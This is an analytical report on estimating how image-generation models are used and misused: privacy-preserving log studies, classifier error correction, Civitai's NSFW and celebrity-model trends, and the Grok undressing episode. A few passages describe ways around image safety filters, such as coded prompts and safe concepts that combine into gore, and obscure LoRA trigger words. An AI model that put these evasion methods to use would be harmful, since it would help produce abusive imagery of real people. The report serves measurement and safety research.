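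Even a real difference between countries may come from who uses Gemini in each one. A country where many shopkeepers use it will have more product pictures, and so more requests to put clothes on models, even if its shopkeepers ask for the same things as shopkeepers elsewhere. Tucker-Ray and colleagues mention different user bases, holidays and local trends as possible explanations but don't choose between them.

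### What the filters removed

The study doesn't report what share of conversations falls into each of its five categories. Social and viral images account for 45 percent of the clusters, but a cluster can have 50 conversations or many thousands. Even if the shares were public, they would not represent all image use, because the researchers first removed a great deal of data.

They left out conversations that were too unclear to classify or fitted none of the categories. They then read the titles and summaries of the recreation clusters and kept only those that matched trends they already knew from the press, social media and blogs. Someone who made pictures for a private hobby that none of these sources had covered would not be in the results. The figure of nearly 80 percent for people therefore describes known trends, and personal use in general could look quite different.

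Tucker-Ray and colleagues conclude that people use the models for much more than viral trends. The clusters support this, since they include chemistry diagrams, restaurant menus and floor plans. But four of the five categories were for practical uses from the start, so the variety of the clusters cannot show what share of all use is practical.

The last filter dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. A use that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 21 times among 2.1 million. By chance the count might be 15 or 30, but it would almost never reach 50, so the use would have no cluster of its own. To reach 50 on average, a use has to occur in at least 1 of every 42,000 conversations, and the clustering has to put all of them together. The required frequency is probably higher in practice. Clusters average up to about 2,500 conversations, so 60 similar requests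 could easily end up in a larger cluster whose description would omit them.

A rare use can still involve many images. If it accounted for 1 in 100,000 of the 50 billion images, that would be 500,000 images.

None of the categories or features concerns harmful requests, so the study doesn't measure misuse. A request for a sexual image of a real person would probably be classed as recreation or "none of the above". The filters would remove it either way unless its cluster happened to match a known trend, so the absence of misuse from the results isn't evidence that misuse is rare.

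Differential privacy alone would not have prevented Google from measuring it. When a program discovers categories in private data, each category needs a minimum size, because the existence of a tiny one could reveal that someone made the request. If analysts define a category in advance, they can publish its noisy count however small it is. With ε = 1 for that count, a true total of 21 would usually come out between 18 and 24. The researchers already had a model answering yes-or-no questions about every conversation, and they could have included one about a defined kind of misuse. The estimate would be useful only if the model's labels were accurate.

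### What the design gains

Because nobody could read the conversations, Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check the labels by hand. They relied on methods that others had tested on public data, and they analyzed only the text, not the pictures. They call the results "directional", meaning that a large difference between categories is probably real but its exact size is uncertain. The added noise also prevented precise comparisons of prompt length and wording.

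In return, the study covers private requests in many languages and countries, which no community log does. No employee had to look at family photos or read prompts about them. The guarantee applies to everything the study reports, and would hold even if a language model had copied someone's name into a summary. It also lets a company publish results it might otherwise keep to itself, though the company still chooses the questions and holds the original data.

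The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for people who use the models often. The factor of 1.04 could grow to about 1.5 for someone with ten conversations in the log, and to about 7.4 for someone with fifty. Liu and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both list protection for a person's whole history as future work.

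## Estimating how many requests are harmful

To estimate what share of image requests are harmful, an analyst has to define the harm, flag requests that might qualify, check some by hand, correct the count for labeling mistakes and work out a margin of error. DiffusionDB is a useful case because Wang and colleagues looked for harmful prompts in it and measured how often their detectors were wrong.

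### Defining the harm

Every detector has a built-in definition of harm, which may differ from the analyst's. Wang and colleagues scored prompts with a multilingual toxicity model, using the higher of the probability that the text was toxic and the probability that it was sexually explicit. A calmly worded request for a bloody battle could therefore score low, and an insult with little bearing on the picture could score high. Their image detector added up the probabilities of three sexual categories, so it didn't cover violence, although the server's NSFW ban did.

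Neither score measures harm. A nude in the style of Rubens might count as NSFW, while both detectors would probably miss a fake photograph of a mayor taking a bribe.

People disagree about these categories too. For *UnsafeBench* (2024), Qu, Shen and colleagues labeled 12,932 pictures as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, using 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL-E. Their kappa was 0.47, which they call moderate agreement. This disagreement matters because the usual corrections for a classifier's mistakes treat the human label as the truth.

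### Searching for names and keywords

Wang and colleagues looked for misuse with a program that recognizes names in text. Politicians' names appeared often, and some prompts mocked them or described them under arrest. Female celebrities were also common, though less so than artists and politicians, and some prompts naming them were sexual and "could be considered nonconsensual pornography". A keyword search found prompts for false news scenes, including scientists tampering with a vaccine and an invented episode in the war in Ukraine.

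This is good evidence that people on the server typed such prompts, but Wang and colleagues give no figures for how common the sexual prompts or the false news scenes were.

The wording also doesn't show what the image is for. The same prompt for a picture of a politician in handcuffs could be used for a satirical blog or for a post claiming that the arrest really happened. Someone who asks for the vaccine scene may want to spread the conspiracy theory or to illustrate an article debunking it. Researchers can therefore use names and keywords to find requests that may be meant to deceive, but not to confirm that they are.

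The case for counting sexual prompts about real people as harmful is stronger. Whether the user meant to deceive anyone matters much less, because a sexual picture can hurt the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. The main remaining doubt is whether the model produced a recognizable likeness. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024), a safety test of Stable Diffusion models, found that pictures of public figures generally didn't count as harmful because the celebrities didn't look realistic. Image models have improved a lot since then, so that finding is probably out of date.

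Keyword searches return many harmless results even when every keyword describes something unsafe. Qu and colleagues used 158 such keywords to search Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images, and retrieved 7,117 pictures. They judged 2,216 (31 percent) unsafe and 2,870 safe, and could not classify the rest. The unsafe share of the whole gallery could be far lower than 31 percent, since the researchers only looked at pictures that matched their keywords.

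Searches also miss harmful requests. A list of famous names won't include a classmate or a former partner, and a misspelling or nickname may not match it. Users also have a reason to avoid obvious words when a filter or moderator is looking for them. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) invited people to find prompts that lead image models to produce harmful pictures. The participants' tactics included coded language and unsafe combinations of safe ideas. For example, a prompt that mentions only a sleeping animal and a red sauce can produce what looks like a dead animal in blood. Someone who reads only the prompt could miss this as easily as a program would.

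An English keyword list will miss most requests in other languages. This makes little difference to the total in DiffusionDB, where a language detector classified 98.3 percent of the distinct prompts as English. It could make a very large difference in a worldwide log such as Google's.

### How accurate DiffusionDB's detectors were

Wang and colleagues also checked samples of 2,000 prompts and 5,000 images by hand. They treated any item that scored above 0.5 as flagged. Flagged items were rare, so a random sample would have contained too few to measure precision well. They oversampled flagged items to make up half of each sample.

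Unflagged items make up half of the sample but nearly all of the collection. This doesn't affect precision, which depends only on flagged items, but it distorts recall, because the NSFW items that the detector missed are all unflagged. Each missed item in the sample therefore has to count for several in the collection.

Wang and colleagues publish the recall before and after this adjustment, and the difference between the two reveals roughly how many items the detectors flagged. The numbers below are a reconstruction from those rates, assuming that each sample was split exactly in half:

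| | Prompts | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged items checked | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| NSFW among them | about 360 | about 790 |
| Unflagged items checked | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| NSFW among them | about 16 | about 22 |
| Weight of each missed item | about 11 | about 80 |
| Precision | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Recall before adjustment | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Recall after adjustment | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Implied flagged share of the collection | about 8% | about 1.2% |

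After adjustment, the 16 missed prompts count as about 180, so recall for prompts is 360/(360 + 180), or 67 percent. The image detector seems nearly perfect before the adjustment, but the adjusted estimate is that it misses 70 percent of NSFW images.

Precision and recall are enough to correct a flagged share. The share of all items that are both flagged and NSFW equals the flagged share times precision. It also equals the true share times recall, so

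true share = flagged share × precision / recall

If the prompt detector flagged 2 percent of prompts, the true share would be 2 × 0.36 / 0.67, or about 1.1 percent. If it flagged the 8 percent implied by the adjustment, the true share would be about 4.5 percent. For images, precision and recall are almost equal, so the true share is about 1.3 percent, close to the flagged share. The flags give a nearly correct total, but they would be a poor way to remove NSFW images from the collection, because two thirds of the flagged images are harmless and most NSFW images are not flagged.

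These estimates depend heavily on the few NSFW prompts that went unflagged. The sample of 1,000 unflagged prompts contained 16, but by chance it could easily have contained 10 or 25. Recall would then be 77 or 57 percent, and the NSFW share 3.9 or 5.3 percent. The accuracy figures also hold only for a cutoff of 0.5. Researchers who choose a different cutoff, as Wang and colleagues invite them to, need to measure precision and recall again.

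### When the harm is rare

Precision depends on how common the harm is as well as on the classifier. Specificity is the share of harmless items that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged. The table follows a classifier with 90 percent recall and 99 percent specificity through a million requests:

| True share harmful | Correct flags | False alarms | Flagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
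| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1.9% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 1.01% | 0.9% |

In the last two rows, the true share falls to a tenth of its previous value, but the flagged share barely changes because nearly all the flags are false alarms. Even a better classifier can have this problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1 percent of items break a rule, a classifier with 99.9 percent specificity is wrong about roughly half of the items it flags.

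Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen dealt with the same problem in medical screening. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), they showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease, and gave a correction. Let θ be the true share, p the flagged share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Flags come from harmful items that the classifier catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

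p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

For the third row of the table, this is (1.089 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.1 percent, as it should be.

The Rogan–Gladen formula doesn't use precision, so it can work on a log where the harm is more or less common than in the log used to test the classifier. By the same reconstruction as before, DiffusionDB's prompt detector has a false-positive rate of about 5.6 percent. Suppose an analyst uses it on another log, where only 0.5 percent of prompts are NSFW. It would flag about 5.9 percent of all prompts, with a precision of 6 percent instead of 36. An analyst who reused the old precision and recall would estimate an NSFW share of 3.2 percent, more than six times the true share. The formula would give 0.5 percent if recall and the false-positive rate were the same in both logs.

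A filter's error rates on a log may differ from its error rates in testing. Qu and colleagues tested filters with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On sexual content, Stable Diffusion's safety filter scored 0.83 for pictures from the web and 0.73 for AI-generated ones. Artistic styles and grids of several pictures also made some other filters less accurate, so a filter tested on photographs could have quite different error rates on a log full of oil paintings.

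Estimating how common a rare harm is also requires a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. Suppose the real rate is 1 percent and an analyst measures it on 1,000 harmless requests. The classifier would flag about 10 of them, but 5 or 18 would not be surprising. With the flagged share of 1.09 percent from the table, 5 flags would give an estimated true share of 0.7 percent, while 18 would give a negative share, which is impossible.

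*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that includes this uncertainty, along with a rule for dividing the human checks between harmful and harmless examples. For the classifier in the table and a harm present in 0.1 percent of requests, the rule gives nearly 30 harmless examples for every harmful one. The paper also has a formula for when to ignore the classifier and estimate the share from a random human-checked sample of the same size. By that formula, the classifier is worth using when 10 percent of requests are harmful, but the human sample alone is better at 1 percent or below.

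A random sample has its own problem, though. At 0.1 percent, a thousand checks would turn up about one harmful request.

### Checking the likely cases more often

The solution is to check suspicious requests more often and then give each one a smaller weight. Wang and colleagues used a simple version of this, dividing prompts into flagged and unflagged. Dobi and colleagues describe a finer version that Pinterest runs every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest's safety models give each item a risk score, and the system samples items with a probability roughly proportional to that score times the number of views. A language model labels the sampled items, and the system divides each item's weight by its probability of selection.

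In three policy areas, samples drawn using both views and a risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. A poor risk score widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate, because it only affects which items get labeled.

Oversampling risky items too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues concentrated the sample on the riskiest items by raising the risk score to the fourth power, and the margin of error became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Under such a scheme, a violation with a low score is very unlikely to be sampled but gets a very large weight if it is. The DiffusionDB image sample has a milder version of this problem, because about 22 missed images with a weight of 80 each largely determine the recall.

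Mistakes by the language model need a separate correction. Dobi and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen formula once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. They estimate the error rates on a human-checked subsample drawn the same way as the main sample.

### Combining machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small human-labeled sample to correct a large machine-labeled set. For a share, the estimate is

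share the model flags in the whole log + (share people find in the sample − share the model flags in the sample)

Suppose a model flags 3.0 percent of a million prompts as harmful. In a random sample of 2,000 of those prompts, the model flags 64 (3.2 percent), while people find 48 harmful ones (2.4 percent). The model's rate in the sample is 0.8 percentage points too high, so the estimated share of harmful prompts in the full million is 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2 percent.

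The margin of error depends mainly on how often the model's labels differ from the human labels on individual prompts. If they differ on 32 of the 2,000 prompts, the margin is about 0.55 percentage points either way, compared with 0.67 for the human labels alone. If they differ on 64, it grows to 0.78, which is worse than using only the human labels. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the machine labels a weight, which falls toward zero when they aren't informative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. With a good choice of weight, the margin is no wider than with human labels alone.

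Recent papers differ on which correction to prefer. Lee and colleagues favor Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the harm is more common in the log than in the human-labeled set, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. But Rogan–Gladen needs the model's error rates to be the same in both, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly it can fail when they aren't. Fiedler used two language models to grade two other models' answers to biology questions. One graded model was 4.8 percentage points better than the other. When the same error rates were applied to both graded models, Rogan–Gladen estimated that the better one was 33 points worse using one grader and 22 points worse using the other, and both margins of error excluded zero. PPI++, with human labels for each graded model, correctly identified the better model but overestimated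 its lead at around 14 points.

Comparing two prompt logs carries the same risk, because a classifier may misread one community's slang more often than another's. Having people label new prompts from each log is safer than using error rates measured on another log, but it isn't possible when nobody may read the prompts, as in Google's study of Gemini. An analyst there could use the Rogan–Gladen correction with error rates from a public log, but could not check whether those rates applied to the Gemini prompts.

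Claims about differences or trends need particular care. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time. Where there was no real effect, choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions could produce a statistically significant result in 94 percent of cases. Those models are now outdated, but researchers can still choose among models and instructions. Baumann and colleagues recommend committing to both in advance and reporting every combination tried.

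The margin of error also has to allow for related items, such as prompts from the same user. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how often reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar points. To calculate the margin of error, it randomly redrew both whole papers and the classifier's error rates 10,000 times, recalculating the estimate each time. With a prompt log, the analyst would redraw users instead of papers, keeping each user's prompts together.

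## Prompts and images shared on Civitai

Civitai, a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, opened in November 2022 and had 12 to 13 million monthly visitors two years later, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). The site gives posted pictures a content rating, so researchers can track the share of NSFW images each month without building their own detector. It also shows how often people download each model and what they offer to pay for, information that the Discord collections lack.

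### Model variants

Most models on Civitai are variants of a few published ones, such as Stable Diffusion. To make a variant, a user fine-tunes a published model, which means training it further on a small set of pictures, perhaps of one cartoon character, one drawing style or one person. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An image model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves those tables alone and learns a small correction to add to them:

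W′ = W + BA

W is one of the original tables, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same size as W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 8 columns and A 8 rows, so training sets 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The resulting file is small and works only with a full model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes tutorials that list the requirements as about 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a powerful home graphics card.

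Many variants come with a trigger, a word or phrase that the user adds to the prompt to bring out what the variant has learned. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied variants made for purposes that model-sharing sites restrict, and found that many of the triggers had little to do with the variant's purpose. Someone could therefore load a variant of a particular actor and type a made-up word, and a search of the prompts for names would find nothing. To know what a Civitai user requested, a researcher needs the list of variants as well as the prompt.

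### How a picture becomes public

A picture goes through several steps before it reaches a researcher:

1. The user picks a model and any variants, then writes a prompt and often a negative prompt, which lists things to keep out of the picture. The model can run on Civitai's site or on the user's own computer.
2. The user looks at the results and decides which ones to post, if any.
3. The post usually includes the prompts, settings and names of the models, but a picture made elsewhere may arrive without its prompt.
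4. Civitai rates the picture PG, PG-13, R, X or XXX, using automatic classifiers and some human review.
5. Researchers download the posts that are still on the site that day.

Step 2 removes most of the evidence. Civitai reports that users created 599.6 million images or videos on the site in 2024 and published 39.9 million images. Some of the published images were made on private computers, so at most about one in fifteen of the site's own creations became public. Researchers can't tell from the public record whether the unpublished ones were tamer, more explicit or just lower in quality.

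### A rising share of NSFW images

For *Civiverse* (2024), De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic collected data on 6,546,165 images that people posted between October 2023 and April 2024, including about 6.1 million different prompts. They counted an image as NSFW if its rating was above PG-13. Their monthly totals give these changes:

| | October 2023 | April 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posted images | 405,920 | 1,853,760 | 4.6 times |
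| Rated R, X or XXX | about 224,000 | about 1,352,000 | 6.0 times |
| Rated PG or PG-13 | about 182,000 | about 502,000 | 2.8 times |
| NSFW share | 55% | 73% | |

The tamer images did not disappear. Their number nearly tripled, but NSFW images grew twice as fast.

Most of the posted images were NSFW, but this does not establish the conclusion by De Rosa Palmini and colleagues that users predominantly prefer to generate explicit content. As in the Discord logs, a few heavy users could account for much of the NSFW share. Researchers could check this using the hashed user names in the collection.

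As with "8k", common words in these prompts may show what people think the models respond to more than what people like. After "masterpiece" and "best quality", the most frequent specifiers include "solo" and "long hair", which are also among the three most common triggers that Wang, Xu and Lin found. Both terms look like tags from the anime image boards whose vocabulary people often use to label training pictures.

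*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) extended the series to 40,630,560 images. The NSFW share rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. The 80 percent may not be directly comparable with the 73 percent for April. In comparing pictures of women and men, the paper counts everything above PG as NSFW, including PG-13, which on Civitai covers revealing clothes and light gore. If the 80 percent follows the same rule, it includes some pictures that would count as safe in *Civiverse*.

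The ratings contain errors too. Wagner and Cetinic cite evidence that NSFW classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men, and in a sample of 40,636 images they found about six women for every man. This bias could inflate the share of images rated NSFW in every month, but it would explain the rise in that share only if the errors or the mix of pictures changed over the two years.

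### Changed wishes or different users

The rise could mean users came to want more explicit pictures. Wagner and Cetinic describe a pattern consistent with a feedback loop, in which explicit posts attract more reactions, creators earn virtual currency for popular work, and the growing number of such posts makes them seem normal. Part of the rise could happen without any change in what people make, if they post more of the explicit pictures they would once have kept private.

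The rise in the NSFW share may instead have come from a change in who uses the site. Services such as DALL-E block explicit requests, so people who want explicit images have a reason to gather on a site that allows them. The *Civiverse* totals show that newcomers could have produced the whole increase without any change in existing users' tastes. If everyone who posted in October 2023 had posted exactly the same mix in April, 78 percent of the other 1.45 million April images would have to be NSFW to bring the overall share to 73 percent.

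Because posts more than quadrupled in six months, newcomers probably account for a good part of the rise in the NSFW share. Researchers could use the user hashes to check whether people who were already posting in October had a higher NSFW share by April.

The available models also matter. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared variants of three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. Stability AI had removed adult images from the second generation's training data, and that generation had 20 variants tagged NSFW for every 100 other variants. The first generation had 49 per 100, and SDXL, released in July 2023, had 69. Some of the rise may therefore reflect people switching to a model that could make pictures they already wanted.

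### Models of real people

Posted images are a bad place to look for sexual deepfakes, meaning realistic fake sexual pictures of real people. Even before 2025, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people, but it allowed variants that could make them as long as the example pictures were tame. Someone could download a variant and make explicit pictures on their own computer, and those pictures would not appear in *Civiverse*.

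Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's programming interface to find every model variant tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, with a total of 14,908,183 downloads since November 2022. Wagner and Cetinic found 33,804 using a different label, which marks a model as depicting a real person. Those made up 15 percent of all the add-on variants on the site.

The often-quoted figure that 96 percent of these models depict women comes from a smaller set. Hawkins and colleagues collected 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer model from Black Forest Labs. The variants came from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. The researchers excluded those with few downloads and labeled the rest by hand. Of the 2,083 that depicted an identifiable person, 2,008 depicted women. Most of the popular models in the full set of 34,439 also depict women: of the 100 most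 downloaded, 97 depict women and one depicts a man.

The number of models is a poor measure of how many people uploaded them or are depicted in them. One account uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one. Several models can also depict the same person. Wagner and Cetinic had three language models identify the people from the file names, kept only the cases where the answers agreed well enough, and identified 8,243 people. This method can find only people with some public record, so it would miss a model of a private person such as a neighbor.

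Downloads also don't show what people made, since one person may never open a model and another may use it to make thousands of pictures. Only 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and 0.1 percent had "nsfw". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders hid sexual purposes to stay within the rules. This is plausible, because some descriptions mention that the model tends to produce nudity, but the tags and download counts don't show how many of the 15 million downloads led to a sexual image.

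### What people offer to pay for

A bounty is a public offer of payment for a picture, a set of training data or, most often, a new model variant. The requester describes what they want, usually adds example images, and offers Buzz, a virtual currency that costs a dollar per thousand. Other users compete by submitting entries.

Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted on Civitai from October 15, 2023 to January 30, 2025. Requests for LoRA variants made up 62 percent and requests for images 30 percent. The researchers counted a bounty as NSFW if Civitai rated any of its example images R or higher. They then used GPT-4.1 to sort the remaining 2,752 bounties by theme. This identified more NSFW requests from their titles and descriptions, bringing the total to 48 percent. Fictional characters were the next most common theme, at 30 percent. The average payment was $6.00 for an NSFW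 request and $5.30 for any other.

The 48 percent figure depends on Civitai's strict ratings. Ghosh and colleagues ran the example images through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged at least one image in 31 percent of the bounties that included examples. By Civitai's ratings, about 45 percent of the same bounties were NSFW. Under either standard, one explicit example is enough to label the whole request as explicit, even if the requester would have accepted something milder.

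The weekly NSFW share of bounties passed half by September 2024 and kept rising, much like the share among posted images. This makes it less likely that the rise among posted images came only from people becoming less shy about posting. It doesn't help show whether users' wishes changed or new users arrived, because either would affect bounties too.

About 7 percent of the bounties (323) asked for a real person, and 289 of those asked for a woman. Only 24 of the 323 counted as NSFW, which is probably an undercount. GPT-4.1 refused to process the most explicit images, so it read only the title and description of bounties rated NSFW and would have missed a request that identified the person only in a picture. Requesters may also have asked for a harmless-looking variant that they planned to use for something else.

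Bounties also overrepresent whatever existing models do badly. With thousands of celebrity variants available for free, few people needed to pay for another one of a famous actor. The three kinds of record therefore give very different impressions of the same activity:

| Record | What one entry shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Posted image | Someone got this result and chose to publish it | Private results, and anything the rules keep off the site |
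| Download | Someone took a copy of a model | Whether they used it, and for what |
| Bounty | Someone described a wish and offered money | Wishes that free models already satisfy |

Users posted a few hundred bounties for depictions of real people in 15 months, but download counts show that interest in such pictures was far greater.

### When the rules change

Civitai tightened its rules on depicting real people in three stages. In August 2024 it banned bounties for depictions of real people, although Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. In April 2025 it stopped users from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. It also banned several kinds of sexual content under pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. On May 22, 2025, Civitai announced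 in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, including PG ones. It said payment companies required the change.

The May ban applied to old posts as well as new ones, so a researcher who downloads Civitai's 2024 images today should find far fewer of real people than Wagner and Cetinic could have found in January 2025. Anyone reporting a count from the site therefore needs to give the date of the download as well as the dates of the posts.

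Many of the models survived elsewhere. Users organized on Discord to save them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Wang, Xu and Lin found 997 models that Civitai had removed but that were still available through an archive site. They looked only at models the archive had kept, so their count doesn't show what share of the removed models survived.

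Wang, Xu and Lin also describe a sudden migration from Civitai to the archive on April 24, 2025, the day after the April rules, but it looks more as if people were saving copies of models than leaving. The archive lists copies of models from other sites, and the number of new models on Civitai that fit the study's categories barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

The same study, with data up to May 31, 2026, found 935 models of real people across eight sites. This count isn't directly comparable with the 34,439 from before the ban, because the two studies searched differently. Hawkins and colleagues took every model with a certain tag. Wang, Xu and Lin searched for 99 words connected with ten kinds of restricted content, so they would miss a model whose page gave only a person's name. The ban must have removed a great many models from Civitai, but the two counts aren't enough to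 establish how many remain in circulation.

Their overall total of 23,947 models for "harmful services", 10,678 of them on Civitai, covers any purpose that even one of seven sites prohibits or restricts. More than a third of the models involve copyrighted or trademarked material, and two of the earliest draw Pokémon and Naruto characters. A later version of *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports over 29,000 models with suggestive names on Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026. The search terms included "realistic" and "girl", and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that such words don't prove that a model is for abuse.

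Bans on one site can also push activity onto others. In July 2025 a rival site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models too, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that the models' creators were running out of easy places to host them. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied what happened on three forums where people share sexual images after the US House of Representatives passed a law against deepfake pornography in April 2025 and a major deepfake site closed a week later. For each forum, the study used activity in the other pornographic sections to predict how active the deepfake sections would have been without these events.

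Deepfake posts and requests rose above predicted levels on all three forums. On one forum, the increase began before the vote, so the law and the closure can't explain all of it. Civitai's ban came less than three weeks after the closure, and some Civitai users may have contributed to the later increase. The forum data can't distinguish them from people who came from the closed site or were new to deepfakes.

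## Requests to Grok on X in the winter of 2025–26

Civitai users decide which of their pictures to publish, so most of what they make never enters a public record. Pictures requested from the @Grok account on X were public by default. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Anyone on X could mention @Grok in a public reply and ask for a picture, or for a change to the photo in the post above, and the account posted the result in the same thread. In *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that studies online platforms, contrasts this with separate chatbots, whose users choose whether to share a picture.

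A researcher could therefore see what someone asked for, when, under whose post, and what came back, even if the requester disliked the result. The Discord logs of 2022 contain much of the same information, but the people in them had joined a server to make images, while many of the people in the Grok record had only posted a photo of themselves.

*@GrokSet* (2026), a dataset of public conversations with the @Grok account, starts from Grok's replies, so it misses requests that got no answer. It also misses posts that X removed before collection, so it treats its rate of toxic content as a lower bound. According to *Asking Grok* (2026), people mostly used @Grok to get, clarify or check information, so it was not mainly an image tool.

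### From the editing feature to the restrictions

Requests to undress people in photos had been increasing throughout December 2025, according to AI Forensics. The main events after that were:

- **December 29:** Musk announced that X users could edit any image on the site with one click.
- **December 31:** Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged.
- **January 9:** X limited image requests to @Grok to paying subscribers. (Some accounts give January 8.)
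- **January 14:** X announced that it had blocked the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users as well.

By then regulators in several countries had opened investigations.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company to count Grok's images. Grok posted more than 4.4 million from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

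Use probably started to climb when the editing feature appeared, before Musk posted his picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, put the total from December 29 to January 8 at about 4.6 million images. If both totals are right, Grok posted roughly 100,000 images a day on December 29 and 30, up from about 16,000 a day in the week before. From December 31, it averaged nearly 490,000 a day.

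### Three measurements of the same flood

AI Forensics, the Center and the New York Times each estimated how many of these images were sexual. AI Forensics' lead researcher published its results first, on January 5 (Bouchaud 2026, *Grok Unleashed*), and the other two followed on January 22. This report takes the definition used in the Center's study from Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* and the details of the classifier from Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026).

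| | Bouchaud | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | December 25 to January 1 | December 29 to January 8 | Examined January 1 to 7, applied to December 31 to January 8 |
| Sample | 20,000 images requested by 8,500 users | Random 20,000 of about 4.6 million | 525,000 of about 4.4 million |
| Classifier | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1-mini | One model to find women, another to judge sexual content |
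| Human check | 100 images | F1 score of 95%; all images of children checked by hand | A selection of posts |
| What counted | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | A photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | Sexualized imagery of women |
| Result | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |

Chance in drawing the samples cannot explain a spread from 41 to 65 percent. For the Center's figure, the margin of error is

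1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percentage points either way. The other two samples would have margins at least as small if they were random.

The estimates depend heavily on whether they count everyone or only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81 percent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so about 43 percent of all images showed women in minimal attire, close to the New York Times figure of 41 percent, which counted only women. If women also made up 81 percent of the Center's sexualized images, its figure for women alone would be about 53 percent, which would halve the gap between the Center and the Times.

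Some of the remaining difference may come from how the classifiers define sexual content. The Center counted any photorealistic person in swimwear, even one who wore it in the original photo. Conger and colleagues probably used OpenAI's moderation tool, which they link to, to judge sexual content. On Civitai's bounties, that tool flagged far fewer requests than the site's own ratings did. Conger and colleagues also call their estimate conservative.

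The studies also cover different periods and choose images differently. Bouchaud's period includes four days before the editing feature existed, and the report describes the collection as not exhaustive but doesn't explain how the 20,000 images were selected. Conger and colleagues don't explain how they chose their 525,000. Only the Center reports taking a random sample of everything Grok posted during the period it studied, so its percentage is the safest to scale up, if readers keep its broad definition in mind.

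Labeling mistakes matter more here than sampling error. If the Center's F1 score applies to its "sexualized" label, the true share could be from about 59 to 72 percent, depending on whether the mistakes were mostly false alarms or misses. Bouchaud's hand check "confirmed these fractions", but a check of 100 images has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

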